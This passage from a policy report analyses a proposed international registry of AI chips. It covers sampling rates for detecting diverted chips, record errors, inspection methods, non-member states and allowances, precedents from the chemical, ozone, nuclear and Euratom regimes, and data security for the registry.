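The number of missing chips that matters depends on which training runs the treaty forbids and how long a run may take before somebody notices. Chips therefore have no natural threshold like the 8 kilograms for plutonium. The table gives four possible thresholds and, for each, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of that many chips from a world stock of 20 million. For simplicity, every chip is assumed to be an H100.

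| H100s missing | What they could do | Chips to check per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | A run of 10^24 operations in two years | 3.4 million |
| 130 | The same run in 90 days | 456,000 |
| 5,300 | A run of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days | 11,300 |
| 100,000 | A run of GPT-4's size in about five days | 600 |

The limits of 10^24 operations and a group of 16 come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sampling could not enforce either limit with a reasonable number of inspectors. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector, checking for 130 missing chips four times a year would take about 1,800 inspectors. If the significant quantity were 5,300 chips, it would take about 45.

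Two earlier calculations gave very different totals, mainly because they used different thresholds. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips working for a year. To allow for growth, he assumed there would be 2.5 billion AI chips in the world, and found that inspectors would need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90 percent chance of catching a violation. He estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items and checks 25,000 seals a year. With today's 20 million chips, his formula gives about 460 to 4,600 checks a year.

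Baker also estimated the cost of interrupting work. Even if checking one chip stopped a hundred chips for a day and AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, his inspections would cost about 0.006 percent of that output. He estimated 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. As he says, these numbers are very rough, but the assumptions mostly exaggerate the cost.

Shavit's scheme was meant to catch training runs rather than missing chips. Each chip would save a record of the model in its memory about once every ten days, at random times, and an inspector who found a record from a forbidden run would have evidence against the owner. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, 232 inspectors would have to make about 19,000 checks a month, or 232,000 a year. So many checks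 are needed because such a run would use only about 1,300 of the ten million chips for a month.

Larger training runs are much easier to catch. Shavit calculated that with ten million H100s in the world, inspectors would need 2.4 million checks a year to find a run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but only about 6,000 to find one 400 times as large.

Owners could also pool their chips. Shavit worries that a government might make several companies each contribute a few chips to one run, so that an audit of any one company would probably find nothing. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Inspectors should therefore apply the significant quantity to a whole country, and preferably to the whole world. This need not mean more checks. If inspectors examined the same proportion of every owner's chips, they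 would check as many in total as if one owner held them all.

Inspectors would also have to count computing power instead of chips. A state would need only about 2,300 of Google's TPUv7s to match 5,300 H100s, so inspectors would have to check more than twice as large a share of the TPUv7s. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear material, sorting it into groups of like items and calculating a separate sample for each.

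The number of chips that a given model requires keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from decade to decade. The significant quantity for chips therefore has to fall too, and halving it roughly doubles the number of checks. A figure fixed in a treaty's main text would soon be out of date, so states should let a technical body revise it.

### Record errors and false alarms

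A registry of a million chips would contain mistakes. If 0.1 percent of its entries gave the wrong location, 1,000 chips would not be where the registry placed them, just as if a state had diverted 1,000. The sample of 2,990 would then contain about three mismatches on average, and would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, even if every chip were held lawfully.

An error rate of 0.1 percent is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a stock of a million chips would need about 1,100 replacements every three months. If owners updated the registry only once a quarter, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, repairs alone could produce a 0.1 percent error rate by the end of each quarter.

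Inspectors could try to allow for ordinary mistakes by raising the alarm only if they found more mismatches than usual. Suppose they expected three and set the threshold at seven. An honest state would then face a false alarm in about 3 percent of rounds. A state that had diverted 1,000 chips on top of the ordinary mistakes would produce about six mismatches on average, and inspectors would catch it only 39 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent. To hold both false alarms and missed diversions to about 5 percent, they would need to check around 16,000 chips.

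Investigating each mismatch, as inspectors would investigate a gap in the accounts, would be much cheaper because each round would produce only a handful. If investigators could explain 95 percent of the mistakes, an honest state would still have an unexplained chip in about one of every seven rounds of 2,990 checks. A single unexplained chip should therefore lead to a larger sample at the same site, not an accusation. Nuclear inspectors face the same trade-off at bulk plants. If the IAEA flagged every discrepancy of more than two standard deviations, about 45 of every 1,000 honest accounts would be flagged, but at three standard deviations fewer than 3 would be.

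More frequent updates would also help. An owner who recorded each replacement within a week would have fewer than 100 out-of-date entries per million at any time. Penalties for honest mistakes would probably do more harm than good, because they would give staff a reason to hide mistakes.

### Why inspectors need a working test

These calculations all assume that inspectors will recognise a missing or fake chip when they check it. If dummy servers like the ones at Company-1 fool them, the size of the sample makes no difference. Inspectors who recognised only one replica in ten would have a 26 percent chance of noticing at least one of 1,000 replicas in the usual 2,990 checks.

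The IAEA's glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways to hide a diversion, along with borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Borrowed chips could fool an inspector who only counted them, but not one who asked for particular serial numbers, unless the state could also fake the numbers. Baker also suggests requiring data centers and storage facilities to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that owners can't claim a requested chip has just left.

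According to Lee and colleagues, nuclear inspectors test separately for "gross" defects, where most of the material in an item is missing, "partial" defects, and "bias" defects, where only a little is missing. A state that takes a little from each item has to tamper with many more items to divert the same amount, so inspectors can check fewer items, but they need more precise instruments.

The same reasoning applies to chips. If a state replaced 1,000 H100s with empty cases, inspectors would notice by switching on 2,990 chips. To gain the same computing power by substituting accelerators half as fast, the state would have to replace 2,000 chips. Inspectors would then need to check only about 1,500, but they would have to measure the speed of each. In practice, they might switch on and identify every chip in the sample, then measure the speed of about half.

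No sample, however large, can reveal a false chip that passes every available test, such as one that contains a key copied from a genuine chip. Spending on better identity checks may therefore be more useful than spending on more inspectors.

### Four ways to inspect

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use within about a year to check chips that American companies have exported. A registry's inspectors could use the same methods. The table gives their ratings for effectiveness and intrusiveness, and each method's main weakness.

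| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |
| Site visits | High | Invasive | Cost of staff and travel |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged or faked pictures |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Chips hidden nearby |

To trace documents, an auditor picks a chip at random and follows it through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts to its final building. This is cheap, and software could do much of the reading. But a foreign reseller can withhold its records from an American auditor unless its government helps, so Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to work mainly for American companies and their subsidiaries. A treaty could require its members to open those records. Forged documents would remain a problem, and even genuine ones show only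 where a chip was last delivered.

On a site visit, inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list of what should be there and test the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the company name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check who is answering their questions. BIS often lacks a good list. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not what is in the building now. It requires inventory logs only from certain approved data centers. A registry would provide that list for every site.

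Video can replace some of the auditors' travel. Companies could install fixed cameras, each in view of another to expose tampering, or their staff could carry a camera through the building while an auditor told them where to go. The auditor might ask them to open a particular server or hold up a code, which would be hard to fake with a recording or AI-generated video. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material. However, a dummy server could look real on camera, so the auditor would also need to see each selected machine respond to a test over a connection that the company did not control.

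Random return requests avoid most of the travel, because owners send in the chosen chips within a day or two. Inspectors could sample chips from 950 sites without visiting any. The direct cost would also be small. At the depreciation rate assumed earlier, a chip loses about $120 in value during a week away, so 2,990 requests would cost owners roughly $360,000, plus shipping and the work of removing the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending owners replacements from a reserve stock and starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. An owner who failed to return a chip on time would face an investigation or a site visit.

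A chip that arrives by the deadline was probably still in the country, which is what an export-control agency most wants to know, but it may not have been at its declared site. Suppose a state had moved 1,000 of its million chips to a hidden building at home. A round of 2,990 requests would include about three of them. The state could take those three out of the hidden servers, send them to the embassy and put them back a week later, and their serial numbers and cryptographic keys would all be genuine.

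To catch such a state, inspectors would have to arrive at the declared site before anyone could bring the chips back. Baker recommends random timing and short notice for this reason. He also recommends that inspectors watch the exits and examine whatever leaves the building during a visit. They would need to watch the loading bay for arrivals too, because a hidden building could be only a short drive away.

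## States that stay outside the registry

No treaty can force a state to join a universal chip registry, and a state that joins might not apply its rules. A holdout state is one that does not join, or that joins but does not apply the rules. Inspectors can make unannounced visits only in countries that have agreed to admit them.

### Refusal, incapacity and profit

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, but four states remain outside it (OPCW, 2025). Israel has signed but not ratified it, while North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons. Easier paperwork or better software would not change a refusal based on security concerns like Egypt's.

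Other states join but cannot do what they promised. According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), only 130 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures in July 2025, such as controls on transfers and penalties for violations. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had none or had not reported any. Only nine of those 27 answered that year's request for information. States report this information themselves, so the true figures may be worse. Under a chip registry, a state without the necessary laws could not prosecute someone for holding unregistered chips, so a smuggler would be fairly safe there.

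A state may also be able to enforce the rules but earn more by ignoring them. Belfield calls such a state a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 H100s rented out around the clock would bring in about $175 million a year. A small government could tax that business and sell it electricity while asking little about its customers.

A government that can't keep good records is hard to tell apart from one that profits from the black market, because both file late returns and records that don't match. The OPCW could help a member draft a law, and a registry's staff could similarly offer software, trained customs officers and resident inspectors. A government that lacked only money would have little reason to refuse this help, so repeated refusal would justify more suspicion, and other members could reasonably limit its chip imports until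 it accepted.

### How a lawful sale leaves the record

Suppose a distributor in a member state sells 5,000 H100s to a company in a non-member state. The distributor records the export, which clears the chips from his account. Nobody in the buyer's country has to report what happens to them next. If the company resells the chips to a covert program, the registry's last entry will still be a lawful export.

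The non-member now plays the role that Malaysia and Singapore have played under American export controls. A firm like Company-1 would only need to open an office there. The registry would still make it illegal to hold the chips if they came back into a member state, whereas US controls do not make it illegal to hold them in China. But that helps only if someone finds the chips, and a program inside the non-member would not violate the treaty.

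### Allowances for non-members

Members could refuse to sell any chips to non-member states, but that would also cut off hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses there, and it would give those states' governments a reason to tolerate smuggling. A milder option is to give each non-member an allowance. Belfield's proposal is compatible with this, since it would restrict exports of "large quantities" of advanced chips.

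Members could enforce an allowance from their own records, because the registry would list every chip exported to a given country. The allowance would cap the number of chips that could leak through lawful sales, even if that country's government did nothing. The table assumes that every chip sold to a country outside the registry reaches a covert program.

| Rule | Most that one outsider could leak in three years | Most that ten outsiders could leak |
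|---|---|---|
| No limit | All it can buy | All they can buy |
| 2,000 new H100s a year | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 2,000 H100s in total, with new ones only in exchange for old | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Under a yearly limit, diverted chips could still accumulate. After three years, one outsider could have passed on enough to complete a training run of GPT-4's size in about 12 weeks. The exchange rule would deny replacements to an outsider that had diverted its chips, because it could not hand them back. Members would have to check the serial numbers of returned chips, or a dealer could send in scrap from elsewhere. Members should also set one total for all outsiders and divide it among them, since a covert program could buy from ten countries at once.

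Every state that makes chips would have to respect the limit, because a buyer could exceed an allowance of 2,000 chips with the help of one willing supplier. Scher and Thiergart describe a shared list of countries to which members would not export without, in effect, a licence from an international authority. They doubt that this arrangement could survive if a member later decided to break it.

### Renting computing power from a non-member

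An allowance limits how many chips can leave an outsider's territory, but a covert program can use the chips without moving them. Suppose the outsider keeps all 2,000 H100s in one building, invites foreign officials to count them, and then rents them over the internet to a front company working for a state that has promised to limit its AI training. The officials would find every chip in place, yet the customer could finish a training run of GPT-4's size in about eight months. Diverted chips usually end up with one program, whereas the rented ones could complete four such runs for four different customers in three years.

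The cap is even looser if members count chips only by owner. An American cloud company might build a 50,000-chip data center in the non-member state and keep the chips on its American account. The chips would not count toward that state's allowance, but inspectors would need the host government's permission to visit, and local police could seize the building. Members should therefore count chips by location as well as by owner.

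Rental is already a large part of the market that export controls are meant to restrict. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms dominate the rental of computing power in Southeast Asia. *How will the chip loophole closure affect China's AI development?* (Lim, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access overseas would supply more than a fifth of China's AI computing power. The American rule of November 2026 responded to this trade.

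Members could sell chips only to outsiders that agree to keep customer records and admit inspectors. An outsider could break that promise once it had the chips, though it would lose its supply of replacements. Belfield also mentions selling outsiders chips with deliberately slow links between them. Ordinary customers could still run finished models on them, but combining thousands for one training run would be much harder.

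Outsiders could also rent chips in member states' data centers, where inspectors can see how the chips are used. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit this at first, although its notes say members could ban it. If remote access worked well enough, members could keep the allowance very small without depriving foreign hospitals of AI. The hospitals would then depend on a foreign cloud company and the government that regulates it, which some states would find unacceptable.

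### Outsiders under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar describe how the treaty's trade rules loosen as commercial use increases.

| List | Examples | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | None |
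| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | None since April 29, 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed with a certificate from the importing state |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a non-member state importing certain chemicals must certify their type and quantity, their end use, and the end users' names and addresses. It must also promise not to pass the chemicals on. A chip registry could bar sales of the newest accelerators to non-members and require a similar certificate for older models. These certificates would be somewhat more reliable than the end-user statements that front companies sign today, because a government would be answerable for them. But the convention's inspectors cannot visit non-members to check whether they kept that promise.

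Even among members, the amounts that exporters and importers declare often differ. Rautenbach and Kumar call this a long-standing problem and list some innocent causes, including clerical errors and goods that leave in December and arrive in January. In 2008 the members agreed on common definitions of "import" and "export" for their declarations, both of which exclude goods in transit. That may be sensible for chemicals, but a chip registry would need to record who holds chips in transit countries, because smugglers have used those countries to repack servers.

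Rautenbach and Kumar say the trade measures have helped promote universal membership. The growth in membership fits that claim but does not prove it. The convention had 87 members when it took effect in 1997 and 182 ten years later (Meier 2007, *Interview With OPCW Director-General Rogelio Pfirter*). Many states that joined in that decade had no chemical weapons and little to lose, and might have joined without the trade rules. More than 25 years of restrictions have not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, and Syria joined only under threat of air strikes. Trade restrictions seem to work better on governments with commercial interests at stake than on those that want to keep a weapon, and a state planning a covert AI program would be more like the second group.

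### Outsiders under the Montreal Protocol

All UN member states belong to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, contains its rules on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main controlled substances, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from non-members by January 1, 1990, and stop exporting to them by January 1, 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the substances, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those products from non-members.

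The Montreal Protocol's product ban gave exporting countries a strong reason to join. South Korea, which sold cars and appliances abroad, joined in 1992, and many accounts credit the trade rules. But members had also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the phase-out, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members promised money. The Protocol's near-universal membership is therefore evidence that trade restrictions work when combined with help, and only weak evidence that they work alone.

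Two clauses of the Montreal Protocol would be useful in a chip treaty. Under the first, members may trade with a non-member as if it belonged, provided that a meeting of the members finds it in full compliance and it has submitted the required data. This would suit a government that cannot sign treaties for diplomatic reasons. Under the second, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular substance counts as a non-member for that substance. If a chip treaty had a similar clause and its registry later added high-bandwidth memory, a member that rejected the addition could still buy accelerators but not memory stacks.

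The Protocol also shows why rented computing power is hard to cover with a trade ban. Members had to consider banning imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They took up the question in 1993 and never imposed a ban. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but usually cannot tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with them. An AI model trained on smuggled chips also carries no physical sign of them, and it may never pass through customs.

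Smuggling grew once the phase-out took effect. Richer members had to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, while poorer ones had until 2010, and Russia missed its deadline. Americans still needed CFCs to refill old car air conditioners, so smugglers brought in new CFCs, often passing them off as recycled CFCs, which were still legal to trade. Most of the countries involved were members, so the ban on trade with non-members did not apply to trade between them.

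In 1997 the members responded by requiring each other to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed substances. WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* confirms that licences are mandatory on both sides of a trade. Customs officers could now ask for a licence, and governments could compare two sets of records. Including used substances was important because smugglers had been exploiting the difference between used and new. A chip registry that covered only new accelerators would be open to the same evasion.

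Licensing did not prevent secret production. Air samples showed that global emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly from about 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China was a member with a licensing system. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and China tightened enforcement. Nothing comparable to air sampling exists for chips, so a member that tolerated unregistered production might go unnoticed for much longer.

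### What AI treaty proposals offer outsiders

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter than either of these agreements. Members would presume that sales of AI chips to each other were acceptable, but sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders advanced chips that are not meant for AI. This rule would cover many ordinary processors, because the draft defines "advanced" as any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or a finer one.

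States that join would get access to chips and the right to run AI services under supervision. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits, and economic sanctions if the incentives are not enough. If an outsider were found to be building superintelligence, members could disrupt the project. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on a similar bargain, borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states accept limits in return for access to the technology.

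Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an outsider that had been far behind buying enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starting to build a data center. Members would want to be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so he recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice.

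Leaks to outsiders could therefore break up the treaty even if no member cheated, because they would give members a reason to leave. Finke notes that a shorter construction time would require a different notice period. Under the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 130 H100s could complete a forbidden run in 90 days, and an outsider could install that many in an existing building within days. Four months' notice would be far too long, so members would have to rely on keeping chips from reaching outsiders.

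### The cartel objection

Denying chips to outsiders would leave a few countries deciding who could have advanced computing. Belfield anticipated the objection that this is unfair, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is especially open to it. The United States and China would initially make up its executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. A country such as India could join, obey every rule and still be unable to build its own chip industry, while American companies went on renting computing power to it.

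Exclusion can also backfire. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Export controls on chips have already given China a reason to develop its own. If excluded states pooled their money and bought chips from Huawei, their exclusion would have created a rival supply chain with no registry.

Belfield replies that the controls already affect the whole world and would probably continue without a treaty. At present, a Chinese company cannot regain access by accepting inspections. Under his proposal, an excluded state could ask to be reassessed and, if it passed, import chips again. He adds that governments have a legitimate reason not to supply a compute haven, because an unsafe system trained there could harm them too.

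This answers the complaint about access to chips well, as long as the entry conditions are clear and the suppliers do not judge compliance by themselves. It does not answer the complaint about equipment. Scher and colleagues support the stricter rule because a state could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. But a country asked to give up chipmaking for decades would want something more certain in return than permission to keep buying chips.

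### Which states matter most

A chip registry could still work fairly well if a hundred countries stayed out, but not if the main producers did. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all joined, they could limit nearly every non-member to an allowance of chips. Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China, which would leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Those three would have to join or accept its rules some other way.

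Taiwan is the most awkward case, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and that it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC if China accepted it.

China makes AI chips outside the five producers' control. Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so large exports seem unlikely soon. But a covert buyer would not need large exports, since one percent of Huawei's expected output in 2026 would be more than four times the allowance in the example above. If China stayed outside the registry, it could supply other states outside it without any record of the sales.

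The next most important states are those that host many chips without making them. American and Chinese technology companies looking for land and electricity have pledged to invest billions of dollars in Southeast Asia (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). Singapore and Malaysia also have trading companies that can move goods quickly. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are large buyers of chips. All of these states depend on imported chips, so the threat to withhold supply should influence them. It would have less influence on a host with many Chinese customers, who might leave if inspectors arrived.

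North Korea would probably stay out, and members would have few sales to withhold because almost nobody can lawfully sell it advanced chips now. It would have to get chips from smugglers, so members could limit its supply mainly by keeping accurate records of their own chips. Most other countries own few AI chips, and members could give them a small allowance until they joined. Members would need to watch for sudden growth in these countries' orders, which could mean that a country had become a transit point for smuggling.

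## Who holds the registry's data

States that join a registry have to agree on who keeps it. Anyone who could read the records would know where the world's computing power is, and a person able to alter them could hide a covert program.

With national registries, each government would keep the detailed records for its own territory and report only totals to the others. With one international database, a central body would hold every entry. With a shared ledger, every member would hold a copy, but owners would seal their entries cryptographically and open them only when inspectors asked.

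| Arrangement | Who could falsify it | Who could block checks | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National registries | The government that keeps the books | The same government, by refusing access | The same government, against its own chip owners |
| International database | Owners and states that report; the central staff | The host state or a dominant member | The central staff, the host, and any spy who gets in |
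| Sealed ledger | Owners and states, before they seal an entry | A state that refuses to open an entry | Whoever sees the opened entries |

Reporting only totals would disable some checks, such as the search for one serial number on two chips in different countries.

### National records and false entries

National registries would be the easiest to negotiate, because no government would have to give its list to a rival. Nuclear safeguards work similarly. In *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the IAEA set out a model agreement under which each state runs its own accounting system and the agency checks the results with its own measurements. States report on each plant or store separately instead of giving only a national total, but the agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. If a state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors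 study it on the state's premises and leave it there. Chip inspectors could likewise bring a list of serial numbers to a national registry office and read the entries there.

A government that runs its own chip registry may also have a reason to falsify it. If the registry office sits inside a ministry, the ministry could order it to leave chips out or record them as destroyed. Only records outside the government's control, such as Nvidia's sales records, would contradict the registry. In a state with weak institutions, a smuggler might get the same result by bribing a clerk.

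A government can also obstruct the checks. Under the model agreement, it may object to particular inspectors, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to a European Union statement to the board, the IAEA could not draw any conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. The IAEA could warn other governments that it did not know where the material was, but it could not send inspectors to find out.

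Nuclear inspections are also weakest in the countries that matter most for chips. In the United States and China, which had nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a chip registry that copied this exception would miss most of the computing power it was meant to count.

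### Control of a central database

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) takes national governments out of safeguards reporting. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that member states have transferred their sovereign rights over safeguards to the Commission. Under *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), the operator of a reactor or fuel plant sends its declarations electronically to the Commission, whose inspectors check them. A government would therefore need the operator's help to falsify the records.

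Euratom's founders accepted this partly because they needed nuclear material from the United States, which was the world's largest source in the 1950s and insisted that its exports remain traceable and in civilian use. Chip-producing states could make a similar demand of their customers. But Euratom also relies on the courts and institutions of the European Union, and the United States and China have no comparable shared institutions. Even so, Euratom's members kept an exemption for material in military use, which in practice benefits France. The same exemption in a chip registry would hide any covert program that a defence ministry ran.

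A central body would be harder for an ordinary member to corrupt but a more attractive target for a powerful one. The state that hosts it would control visas, police and telephone lines. In 1988 the United States refused the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to address the United Nations in New York, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. A state can also dominate a body it does not host by choosing its head, paying its bills or supplying its equipment.

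The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would concentrate much of this power in two states. The United States and China would jointly appoint the head of the technical body, could remove that person, and would initially pay for the body's regular budget. Both would have to approve any challenge inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. The draft leaves both free to gather their own intelligence, which gives them some protection but would help a small state without satellites much less. Malaysia would send its records to a body it could not overrule.

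### Mutual inspection in Argentina and Brazil

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had competing nuclear programs, set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Marzo's mid-1990s talk *Afternoon Session* describes how they shared control of it. Inspectors from each country checked sites in the other. Every area of the agency's work had one officer from each country, and the top post changed hands every year. Because its headquarters was in Rio de Janeiro, the agency first negotiated legal protections with Brazil, and later with Argentina.

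About half of ABACC's roughly 70 inspectors came from Argentina and half from Brazil. They did not need to be neutral, because an Argentine engineer had good reason to inspect a Brazilian plant closely. The agreement also covered military work. Inspectors made unannounced visits to a uranium enrichment plant on a Brazilian navy base, though Marzo admitted that military secrecy caused many practical difficulties. By 2018 ABACC had carried out 3,000 inspections, according to its *Messages from the Secretaries*.

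Mutual inspection cannot reassure outsiders, because two governments could agree to overlook each other's violations, so the IAEA also inspects both countries. Its agreement with them requires it to reach independent conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication of ABACC's work, and Marzo said these duties conflicted in practice. Five or six inspectors from the two agencies sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material. Marzo (2025) still credits the common system with making the four-party agreement easier to approve, because the IAEA must consider ABACC's findings.

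The United States and China could staff a registry in pairs in the same way, but they would start from a worse position. Argentina and Brazil had been visiting each other's enrichment plants since 1987, and they exchanged lists of nuclear material and facilities in January 1991, six months before they signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

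### The registry as a target list

A chip registry would create a new security risk because its data would be useful to thieves, smugglers and spies. A truck carrying 50 eight-chip servers would hold about $10 million worth of H100s. If owners had to give 14 days' notice of each transfer, as the draft treaty would require, a corrupt official could sell thieves the date and the route. Smugglers could use the same data to find cloud companies with old chips to sell, and a rival country's spies could see which sites belonged to the army. The IAEA's guidance *Security of Nuclear Information* warns that poorly secured information lets adversaries plan malicious acts with relatively little effort or risk.

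Military planners would gain most from the registry's entries for small sites. Satellites would probably miss a data center with 1,000 H100s, but the registry would list its address. By contrast, attackers did not need the IAEA's files to find Iran's main enrichment plants, which were well known long before they were bombed.

The inspectors' plans would also need to stay secret, because a government that learned in advance which chips they had selected could bring back only those.

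International agencies have rules against such leaks. Under its model agreement, the IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state, and only its board and the staff who need the information may see it. It can publish summaries if the board and the states concerned agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers data handling, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during visits, and breaches. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW can discipline someone who leaks, but the annex exempts the organisation itself from liability.

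If strict secrecy rules kept the registry's staff from showing Washington the Chinese entries, Washington would have to rely on the staff's conclusion that the entries were accurate. Governments would do that only if they trusted the staff.

### Espionage through the UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, lost that trust. It depended on governments for experts and equipment. Time reported that Israel's intelligence agency supplied scanners for listening to Iraqi security units and that the British had been deciphering the intercepts. The units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about the hidden weapons was often also information about his security.

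In January 1999 American newspapers reported that such information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq the month before. American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of their mission (Lippman and Goshko, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999). They also said that UNSCOM had asked for the eavesdropping equipment and that UN resolutions called for such help (*UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Arms Control Today).

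More damaging was a Washington Post report in March, summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, alleging that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They had allegedly done so to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

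Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors had left before the air strikes, so these stories did not end the inspections. But they supported Iraq's long-standing accusation that UNSCOM was spying for the United States. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. UNSCOM's successor could not at first share classified information with intelligence agencies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

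A chip registry would need some contact with intelligence agencies, since their tips led the IAEA to most of the undeclared nuclear sites that Baker studied. It could accept tips without sending any information back. It would also need equipment that no government had built or serviced alone, because an inspected state could reasonably refuse a camera that only American technicians had opened.

### The H20 dispute

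China has already objected to possible American tracking of chips. In July 2025, weeks after Washington reversed a restriction on sales of Nvidia's H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

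The summons is good evidence of how China would respond to tracking run from Washington, but weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers believed. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and CSIS expects it to present even limited tracking as American overreach. But American allies have had related worries. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or dropped purchases of the F-35 fighter, partly because of concerns that the United States could control the aircraft through its software.

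The Chip Security Act, the American bill that would require location checks on exported chips, does not mandate shutdown switches, but the objection would remain because American companies and the US government would still receive the locations. A treaty could have them sent elsewhere. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers for timing chips' replies would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which a treaty body or a group of states could easily afford. Scher and Thiergart point out that such checks might reveal only a chip's general location. That could be enough to show that a chip was still in Malaysia without revealing the building to a potential attacker.

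### Sealed ledgers

A cryptographic commitment lets the owner of a record keep it private and later prove that it has not changed. The owner puts the record through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing a single character of the record would produce a different code. When the owner later shows the record, anyone can run the same function and check that the codes match.

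The record must include a long random number. Otherwise a spy who knew a chip's serial number could use a laptop to hash it with each of 10,000 data center addresses in less than a second and see which result matched the record.

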